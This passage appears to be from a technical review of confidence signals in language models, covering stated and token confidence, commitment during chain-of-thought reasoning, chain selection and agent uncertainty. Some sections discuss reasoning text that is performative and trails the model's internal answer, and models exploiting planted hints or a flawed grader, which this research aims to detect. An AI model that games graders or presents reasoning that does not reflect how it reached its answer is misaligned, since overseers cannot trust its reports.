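Their second argument for evaluation after the fact is that steering, patching and noising had no effect at the token just before the answer, whose activations determine the answer's first token. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations at that position explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in token confidence. The questions were multiple choice, so Gemma had already read every option and could compare them before answering.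 Adding either confidence measure to the activations did not appreciably improve predictions of the other, and the paper concludes that both are partial readouts of one richer internal state. However, a probe can also find two separate signals in the same place, so this evidence doesn't establish a single underlying estimate.

### Confidence and the choice to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared a model's stated confidence with what it does next. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then rates its confidence in a separate call. In a third call, it sees the question and its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which sends "I don't know". The confidence prompt doesn't mention this choice. Token confidence is the probability of the chosen option after temperature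 scaling.

The table gives AUROC for four models that answered without reasoning, on factual questions (SimpleQA) and harder science and engineering questions (MMLU-Pro). For the model's choice to commit to an answer or withhold it, AUROC is the chance that a committed answer has higher confidence than a withheld one. The table uses the ten-phrase version of stated confidence.

| Model and questions | Stated: correctness | Stated: choice | Token: correctness | Token: choice |
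|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

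Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness in all eight cases, by a median of 0.13. Token confidence predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in every case. It usually predicted correctness and the choice about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02, but for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA it predicted the choice clearly better.

The pattern held when the prompt changed. The standard prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and advice to be cautious. Without the warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but the median gap for stated confidence was still 0.16. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think, showed the gap in 15 of 16 cases. Token confidence lost its advantage in these models, with stated confidence the better guide to correctness in four of the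 seven cases where Kumaran could measure both.

A gap of this kind proves little by itself, because a model's choice comes from its own processing, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. If a model abstained whenever its estimate of being correct fell below 70%, that estimate would perfectly predict whether it abstained, even if it predicted correctness badly.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict and tested the remainder. It still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to commitment but not to correctness.

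The test doesn't establish that conclusion, because a mistaken estimate of correctness would leave the same remainder. Suppose two answers have equal token confidence, but the model rates one 80% likely to be right and the other 40% because only the first contains a familiar name. It then commits to the first and withholds the second. If familiarity is unrelated to correctness, the remainder will predict which answer the model commits to but not which is right, even though both ratings were estimates of correctness. Kumaran's reasoning holds only if errors in the rating don't recur in the decision, and there is no reason to expect that when the same model makes both.

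The internal evidence shows more clearly that the rating and the choice have a common source. In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations immediately after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before any prompt had mentioned committing or abstaining. The model's stated and token confidences combined reached about 0.82. Kumaran then took the direction in the activations that tracked stated confidence and removed what it shared with token confidence. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering along the direction specific to token confidence also changed the choice, so both signals influence it to some degree. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

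### Self-assessment, readiness or style

These results partly fit self-assessment, since stated confidence forms before anyone asks for it and usually ranks answers somewhat better than chance. But it leaves out much of what the model's activations contain about correctness. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that the directions encoding accuracy and stated confidence were almost perpendicular in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on items where stated confidence was near chance, and calls this a readout failure. "Failure" may be too strong, because a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information.

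The main difficulty for reading stated confidence as readiness to commit comes from smaller models. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for a confidence from 0 to 100. Separately, they let the models either answer, for 1 point if right and −2 if wrong, or pass for 0. At 90% confidence, answering is worth 0.7 points on average, so a model should never pass. The models stated 90 or more in 87% of cases, yet passed on 27% of those. The correlation between the stated number and the choice was −0.07. Confidence given as a number and confidence given as a phrase by the same model correlated at only 0.13. In the larger models Kumaran tested, that correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.51, so the two formats are not interchangeable there either.

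Training data provides evidence that stated confidence is partly a learned style. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) compared the influence of training examples that resembled the question and answer with that of examples that resembled the expression of confidence. It found that models partly imitated the language of certainty instead of relying fully on the relevant content. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated stated confidence to a compact circuit inside the model and found that intervening on it substantially improved calibration. Both findings are consistent with a habit of sounding sure that is added to some other signal. However, style alone does not explain the steering result well, because a manner of speaking would not be expected to affect whether the model withholds an answer.

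Most plausibly, a rough evaluation of the answer guides both the rating and the choice, and learned habits push the rating upwards. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake before it rates its answer would help to separate evaluation from readiness to commit. A higher penalty should reduce readiness but leave an estimate of correctness unchanged. Kumaran's models gave their ratings before being told about the choice, so the experiment cannot show whether a higher penalty would lower those ratings.

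### Why two useful signals can disagree

A weak correlation is what one should expect from two imperfect signals. If two scores have nothing in common except their relation to correctness, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with correctness:

$$r_{12} = r_{1y}\,r_{2y}$$

Gemma 3 answered 77% of trivia questions correctly. At that accuracy, AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71 correspond to correlations with correctness of about 0.37 and 0.31, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread. If stated and token confidence shared only information about correctness, the correlation between them would be the product of these two, 0.12, which is 1.3% of the variance. The measured correlation is 0.29, so they share something else as well. Both might respond to how familiar a topic is.

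A change of language can also affect stated and token confidence differently. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice exam questions. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated. In African languages, the expected calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence, and a difference remained on questions where both prompts had produced the same answer.

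Combining two signals helps only if each has information about correctness that the other lacks. A random number is uncorrelated with token confidence but would add nothing to it. On the assumptions above, the best combination for Gemma 3 on trivia would have an AUROC of about 0.79, a modest gain over 0.75. Kumaran's multiple-choice results are less encouraging. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, token confidence alone reached 0.66, and adding both forms of stated confidence did not change that. For Gemma 3, adding them lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.59. In the reasoning models, token confidence usually added little to stated confidence. Both signals did help to predict whether a model would commit to its answer, so developers have more reason to combine them to anticipate a model's behaviour than to catch its errors.

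## How an answer becomes certain during reasoning

The signals described so far measure confidence in a finished answer. A model that writes a chain of thought has usually settled on its answer before stating it, as did the model trained only for correctness on HotpotQA. To find out when a model became certain, researchers have to measure its confidence during the reasoning.

### Cutting the chain and forcing an answer

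Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, start with a finished chain and split it into sentences. They keep the first $i$ sentences, add the marker that ends the model's reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and read the probability of the most likely next token:

$$p_i = \max_a P(a \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s_1$ to $s_i$ are the sentences kept, and $a$ is the first token of a possible answer. Repeating this for every $i$ gives a curve. An invented ten-sentence chain might produce these values:

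| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 24 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The third sentence raises the probability by 0.55, and the last seven hardly change it. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. They also set a threshold halfway between the first and last probabilities, which is 0.63 here. They count the model as having no guess when the probability is below this threshold. When it is above, the model has either its final answer or a "mid-guess", a confident answer that it later drops. If the model had given the answer 30 a probability of 0.80 after the second sentence, that would have been a mid-guess.

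The forced answer is what the model outputs when it is made to stop reasoning, which is not quite the same as a conclusion it has reached. Without the added phrase, the model might have continued comparing alternatives.

### The jump and what follows it

Scalena and colleagues measured such curves for GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The evidence for a sudden commitment is the size of the largest rise, since every curve has one. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and most probabilities were close to either their starting or their final level. After the largest rise, the probability stayed above the halfway threshold in every chain.

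When the jump occurred depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The remaining text often contained hedging and rechecking but had little effect on the answer. The paper calls these later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning they don't influence the decision.

To test this, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the reasoning after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier reasoning intact, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The later text still affects the answer, since altering half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers,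 but it tends to be consistent with the earlier reasoning. The comparison favours the second condition, because the model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary.

The reasoning before the jump affected the answer. In some chains, the model made one or more intermediate guesses, with an average probability of 0.69, before revising them. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. The same intermediate guesses tended to recur when the model attempted a problem again.

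If the later steps change nothing, a system could save computation by skipping them. Forcing an answer after every sentence would itself take too much computation, so Scalena and colleagues trained small probes to recognise the final-answer stage from the model's activations. Across all models and datasets, stopping at that stage shortened chains most for Gemma 4 on a set of mathematics problems, where the median reduction was 55%. The probe also stopped 16% of those chains before the jump.

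The savings were smaller in the results for which the paper reports accuracy in detail. On the same problems, GPT-OSS-20B kept 89% of its full accuracy with 39% fewer tokens, or 98% with 26% fewer when the probe required more confirmation. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% with only 6% fewer tokens. The researchers did not test runs with tools, and such runs may have no single answer that the model can be forced to give.

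### Answers that activations reveal first

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked whether someone reading a model's reasoning could tell when the model had settled on its answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, on multiple-choice questions. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: they used a probe on its activations, they made it answer immediately, and they had a second language model read the text so far and either predict the answer or reply that none was clear yet.

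On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the beginning, well before the reader could identify the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in option B stayed above 90%. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

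On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy changed along the chain in a single value, where zero means they changed at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The values for GPT-OSS-120B were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the hard questions.

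Scalena and colleagues concluded instead that the model family matters more than difficulty. Their choice of chains may explain much of the disagreement. They excluded every chain in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Those chains probably came from the easy questions on which DeepSeek-R1 was certain from the start.

Some visible hesitation reflects real uncertainty. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations were about twice as frequent per step in chains where the probe was not confident throughout as in chains where it was. In one chain about Python, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2, then changed it after writing that the question specified Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at the same time. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between such remarks and shifts in the probe. A "wait" in the text therefore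 suggests that the question was difficult for the model, but doesn't reliably show when its answer changed.

### Early certainty from a shortcut

Certainty can jump early and then stay flat because the question is easy, because the model took the answer from a hint, or because the model is stuck on its first idea, and the curve looks the same in all three cases.

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the second case by deliberately creating shortcuts. In one setting, they stated in the prompt that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular number. In another, they trained the model to treat the question's index number as the answer. In a third, the grader used in training accepted any answer divisible by 5. They counted a chain as shortcut reasoning if its answer passed with the shortcut available and failed without it.

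Confidence tended to be high early in shortcut chains and to rise gradually in the others. The researchers summarised each chain's confidence curve by the area under it, which is larger when confidence is high early. The table gives the AUROC for separating the two groups by this area, for a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics.

| How confidence was measured along the chain | Stated hint | Hidden hint | Flawed grader |
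|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next token after an answer prompt | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Probability of "pass" when asked if the answer would pass | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The model's own assessment of its answer did not help in most settings, and the probability of "pass" was sometimes higher for honest chains. The two measures of how far the model had narrowed down its answer worked much better, though they were weaker on code, where the entropy measure scored between 0.64 and 0.77.

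Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging mathematics problems, which matters because a model that is certain after two sentences on a hard problem has probably not worked the answer out. A model may answer a recall question correctly without any reasoning, so the same test would wrongly flag many of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains. Removing the suspected hint and asking again is a more direct check, but it requires knowing what the hint is.

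### The present answer and the final answer

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) distinguish two probabilities. The *commitment*, $\pi_t$, is the chance that the model would be correct if it stopped and answered at step $t$. The *verdict*, $\Phi_t$, is the chance that its final answer will be correct if it continues. Stopping at step $t$ therefore changes expected accuracy by $\pi_t - \Phi_t$. Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the first chain's current answer has a 75% chance of being right and the second's has 25%. Stopping would raise expected accuracy by 25 percentage points for the first chain and lower it by 25 for the second.

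A probe that predicts only whether a chain of reasoning will end in a correct answer can't show whether to stop reasoning. If its forecast is accurate, the expected change in that forecast is zero (the martingale property), whether further reasoning helps or hurts.

Both quantities concern correctness, whereas the curves from Scalena and colleagues show how sure the model is of the answer it would give at each point in its reasoning. That answer can be wrong even when the curve stays flat at 0.95.

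Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 held a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and they sampled four continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Using the correct answers to stop each chain at its best point would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, so the main reason to stop early is to save tokens.

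The researchers then tried to make the model abandon correct answers. At 90 of these points, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to admit an error and adopt a wrong answer. When they forced the model to answer immediately afterwards, it was correct only 32.2% of the time. When it could go on reasoning, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. This is direct evidence that asserting an answer in the text doesn't stop a model from changing it. It is weaker evidence about errors the model makes itself, because here the model could still reread the reasoning that led to the right answer.

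Reports that accuracy falls with long reasoning can also mislead. If three of four unfinished chains hold the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining chains drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Answer changes within chains raised it by 8.5 points, while the removal of finished chains lowered it by 16.8.

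### Reasoning length and stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, all with about 32 billion parameters. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure. Better answers alone can't explain the difference in calibration between GLM-Z1 and its counterpart GLM-4 on trivia questions. The two were almost equally accurate (82.4% and 81.4%), but GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE (0.029 against 0.084) and a higher AUROC (0.777 against 0.675).

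Yoon and colleagues also cut the chains at eleven points and asked for an answer and a confidence at each. Calibration generally improved along the chain in reasoning models, and showed no consistent improvement in the others. To find out which part of the reasoning was responsible, they removed parts of the text written by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and asked it again for its confidence. These are the results on trivia questions:

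| Reasoning the model could read | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the explicit assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives did the most damage, although accuracy hardly changed. It left a one-sided argument for the final answer, which would make any reader more confident too. This suggests that stated confidence depends heavily on the doubts and rival answers already in the text.

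Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, reached a similar conclusion with the same distilled model. They gave it 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned by cutting it off at a limit or adding "Wait" to make it continue. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and with more it reached 0.88. On factual questions, reasoning made the confidence more informative but did not make the answers more accurate. A separate model that read only the reasoning could recover very similar confidences.

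Podolak and Verma go too far in inferring that the model has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty and must discover it by exploring alternatives. Without any reasoning, AUROC on factual questions was already 0.66, and in the activation experiments, Gemma's activations contained information about confidence before anyone asked for it. Podolak and Verma's data also concern ranking more than calibration. Average confidence in wrong answers fell only to about 80%, which is still far too high.

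In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that longer reasoning can make a model overconfident. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 without reasoning training, 47 questions designed to invite a wrong first answer. One asks whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. They used four prompts that asked for increasing amounts of reasoning. Mean confidence in the table is the published accuracy plus the published overconfidence gap.

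| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The evidence for drift is the expected calibration error (ECE) column, where calibration is worst with brief reasoning. Those figures can't be right if they describe the same responses as the other columns, because ECE can never be smaller than the overconfidence gap and so must be at least 0.493 without reasoning. The other columns contradict the paper's title, since the overconfidence gap halved between no reasoning and the most reasoning. The gap did widen between the second and third prompts, but the paper estimates only 40 to 50 valid responses per prompt, so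 an eight-point difference in accuracy is well within chance. Only 42% of all responses were usable, and the excluded responses included answers that hedged instead of giving a number.

Hiremath and Hiremath explain drift with a model of lock-in, in which the language model draws a first hypothesis and every later token tends to support it. Confidence therefore grows with the length of the chain, while correctness depends only on the first draw. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74% with reasoning, but under lock-in it should have stayed at 46% however long the model reasoned. Confidence rose slightly, as lock-in predicts, but much less than accuracy. The mid-guesses that GPT-OSS-20B dropped also show that models can leave a confident first answer. Lock-in may still occur on particular questions. For example, Llama gave the same wrong answer to the question about A, B and C with complete confidence,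 both without reasoning and with a few sentences of it.

The favourable studies used 32-billion-parameter models, most of them trained to reason, on ordinary questions. The unfavourable one used a much smaller model on trick questions, but overconfidence still fell. The reasoning budgets aren't comparable either, because Podolak and Verma enforced theirs, while Hiremath and Hiremath only asked for more or less reasoning. Models follow such requests loosely. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024.

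The length of the reasoning seems to matter less than its content. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports no consistent relation between reasoning length and confidence, and the direction varies by model. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to completed reasoning chains, calibration did not reliably improve. Podolak and Verma saw large gains from the same method, but they started from no reasoning. The first few hundred tokens may be enough to bring up the main alternatives, at least on factual questions.

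### Using token confidence to choose among chains

Confidence measured along a chain can also help choose between several chains. The usual method is majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. Each chain counts equally, even if its reasoning is careless.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, score each response by how far its token probabilities are from uniform. For a response of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, self-certainty is

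$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\ln\left(V\,p_{ij}\right)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$. With a vocabulary of four, equal probabilities score 0, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.12, and 0.97 with three of 0.01 scores 2.08. Every token in the vocabulary has equal weight, so the score depends mostly on how improbable the model considers the tokens it rejects.

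Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty works worse than majority voting when answers are easy to compare. With 64 responses per problem from Llama 3.1 8B on a standard mathematics test, choosing by self-certainty gave the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% for majority voting. Kang and colleagues therefore combine the two methods by ranking the $N$ responses by self-certainty and giving the response at rank $r$ $(N - r + 1)^p$ votes, where $p$ controls how much the ranking counts.

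In their example, six responses ranked from most to least certain give the answers 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. Majority voting picks 50, and self-certainty alone picks 12.5. With $p = 1$, the responses get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes in order of rank, so the right answer, 64, wins with 5 + 4 = 9 votes, against 6 for 12.5 and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for 50.

The gain over majority voting was small. Accuracy on the mathematics test rose from 63.4% with majority voting to 64.1% with the best of four values of $p$, and fell to 60.0% with the worst. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where voting is impossible because no two responses are identical. Using it to choose among 64 programs raised Llama's accuracy to 21.9%, from 19.1% when the model always took the most likely token.

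An average over a whole chain can hide a short stretch of confusion. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced DeepConf to deal with this. It scores each token position by the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

The score is high when one token has most of the probability, because the others then have very low probabilities. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 score 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.4 score 0.80. DeepConf averages these scores over sliding windows of about 2,000 tokens. It then rates the chain by its lowest-scoring window, by the lowest tenth of its windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens (tail confidence). Suppose one chain has nine windows that score 12 and one that scores 4, and another has ten that score 11. The first chain has a higher average (11.2 against 11), but the second rates higher when chains are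 compared by their lowest-scoring window (11 against 4).

Once all the chains are complete, DeepConf keeps the most confident 90% or 10% of them and weights their votes by confidence. The table shows accuracy on two 2025 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, using tail confidence and 512 chains per problem.

| Model and competition | Majority vote | Top 90% kept | Top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
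| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 80.1% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The best-known result, 99.9% on AIME, is a gain of less than one problem out of 30, while DeepSeek-8B gains about four problems on HMMT. Keeping only the most confident 10% of chains can also lower accuracy, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT. If the most confident chains share a mistake, the filter removes the chains that would have outvoted them. Fu and colleagues name confident wrong reasoning as a key limitation.

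DeepConf can also save computation while the model is still writing. It completes 16 chains to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any later chain as soon as a window's confidence falls below it. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME, GPT-OSS-120B reached 97.9% accuracy with 84.7% fewer tokens than majority voting over 512 chains, which scored 97.1%. Part of the saving comes from ending the vote early on problems where the chains agree.

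The accuracy gains may also depend on having hundreds of chains. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 chains per question and found that DeepConf-style scores barely changed the result of majority voting unless only the top 10% of chains were kept. That setting leaves about 13 chains for the vote, compared with 51 in the original experiments.

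## Combining token probabilities over an agent's run

The simplest way to score an agent's whole run is to multiply the confidences in its steps. Twenty steps at 0.95 give a 36% chance of success. That figure is correct if each 0.95 is the step's true chance of success, if any failed step ruins the run, and if the steps fail independently. The last two conditions often don't hold for agents, so the product can be badly wrong even when every step's confidence is calibrated.

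### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Lin and colleagues, in their survey of agents, use a coin flip to show that multiplying calibrated step confidences can give the wrong probability of success for the whole run. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is calibrated, and the product is 1/4, but the agent succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the same confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the agent never succeeds.

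The difference lies in the correlation $\rho$ between the two outcomes. If the steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The coin examples have $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = -1$, and the product is right only at $\rho = 0$. The product can be further off for longer runs. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole run could succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time. The rate is 95% if the same 5% of runs fail at every step, and 0% if every run fails at exactly one step and the failures are spread evenly across the steps.

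Multiplication works if each probability is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded. In the first coin example, these probabilities are 1/2 and 1, which multiply to 1/2. In the second, they are 1/2 and 0, which multiply to 0. An agent's confidence takes account of what it has read so far, but an earlier mistake may not be visible in that text.

Mistakes in agents probably tend to be positively correlated, because an early error spoils later steps. This makes the product too low, and the effect grows over a run. Lin and colleagues derive its size. If a given step succeeds in a share $p$ of all runs, and a share $r$ of runs have had no failure before it, its success rate among those clean runs is

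$$p + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)}$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between success at that step and a clean record before it. With $p = 0.95$ and a weak correlation of 0.1, the rate is 0.955 when 95% of runs are still clean, but 0.979 when only 36% are.

Overconfidence in individual steps, by contrast, raises the product. This effect dominated in the survey's own measurements on short chains of questions, where the product was too high. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, step outcomes were positively correlated for both models tested, and multiplying the steps' average success rates gave too low a figure after the first few steps. Whether the product is too high or too low therefore has to be measured for each kind of task.

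The product also treats every failure as final, but agents can retry a search or fix a bug. If an agent makes three independent searches, each with a 50% chance of working, and needs only one to work, its chance of success is 87.5%, while the product of the three probabilities is 12.5%.

One possible remedy is to count a step as successful whenever the run can still succeed after it. This resolves the second coin example, because the first step then never counts as a success and a confidence of 0.5 in it is no longer calibrated. It does not resolve Lin and colleagues' first example, although they conclude that it removes the whole problem. When both steps depend on the same toss, each still counts as successful half the time, and the product is still 1/4. The definition is also hard to use, since nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible.

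### Which tokens to score and how to combine steps

Researchers mostly use token probabilities to rank runs, because the probabilities are not chances of success. They judge the ranking by AUROC. To score a run, they have to decide which tokens to score and how to combine the scores from its many steps into one.

A typical step contains some reasoning and then an action, such as a call to a search tool. Action tokens affect the outside world, but the reasoning may have already determined the action, in which case the action tokens will have probabilities near 1. Reasoning tokens can reflect the earlier uncertainty, along with a lot of harmless variation in wording. Bouchard and Chauhan score only the action. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to score only the reasoning, divided into planning, choosing a tool and filling in its arguments. Each step's score would also carry over part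 of the previous one, with a discount if the tool returned an unexpected result. The discount addresses the risk that a confident mistake produces a misleading result, which then makes the next step look certain.

Different combining rules can rank the same two runs in opposite orders. Suppose the steps of run A have confidences of 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, and those of run B have 0.80, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.85.

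| Rule | Run A | Run B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.95 | 0.80 | A |
| Last step | 0.99 | 0.85 | A |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.83 | A |
| Mean, weighted towards later steps | 0.88 | 0.83 | A |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.46 | A |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |

Run A contains one doubtful step, and only the minimum depends entirely on that step. The minimum is misleading if the step was a choice between two equally good searches, but the other rules are misleading if it was a guess at a customer's account number. The minimum has some theoretical support, because if the step confidences are calibrated and no failure can be repaired, the run cannot succeed more often than its weakest step, however the steps are correlated.

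### Weighted and inherited uncertainty

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, try to give more weight to the steps that matter. They take the average negative log probability of the reasoning and action tokens as a step's uncertainty $U_i$, multiply it by a weight $W_i$, and combine $N$ steps by their root mean square:

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

Squaring makes one very uncertain step count for more. With equal weights, uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.30 and a root mean square of 0.46. The weights depend on how far the run has drifted from the original question and how poorly each observation fits the action before it. In the full version, a statistical model uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track. Training that model requires people to label the steps of example runs.

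The researchers tested the method on question-answering agents built on two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o, all now obsolete. Averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset, AUROC was 0.653 for the plain mean of step uncertainties, 0.668 for the unweighted root mean square and 0.735 for the full method. Using the distances directly as weights, with no hand-labelled steps, gave 0.726, so nearly all the benefit came from measuring drift rather than from the labelling. The gain was concentrated in StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the plain mean did slightly better than the full method (0.781 against 0.778).

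*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the uncertainty that a step inherits from earlier steps, which can't be seen by looking at any single step. Suppose an agent opens one of two web pages with equal probability, then always answers "yes" after reading the first and "no" after reading the second. Its answer is certain once it has opened a page, but across runs it gives each answer half the time, entirely because the choice of page is random.

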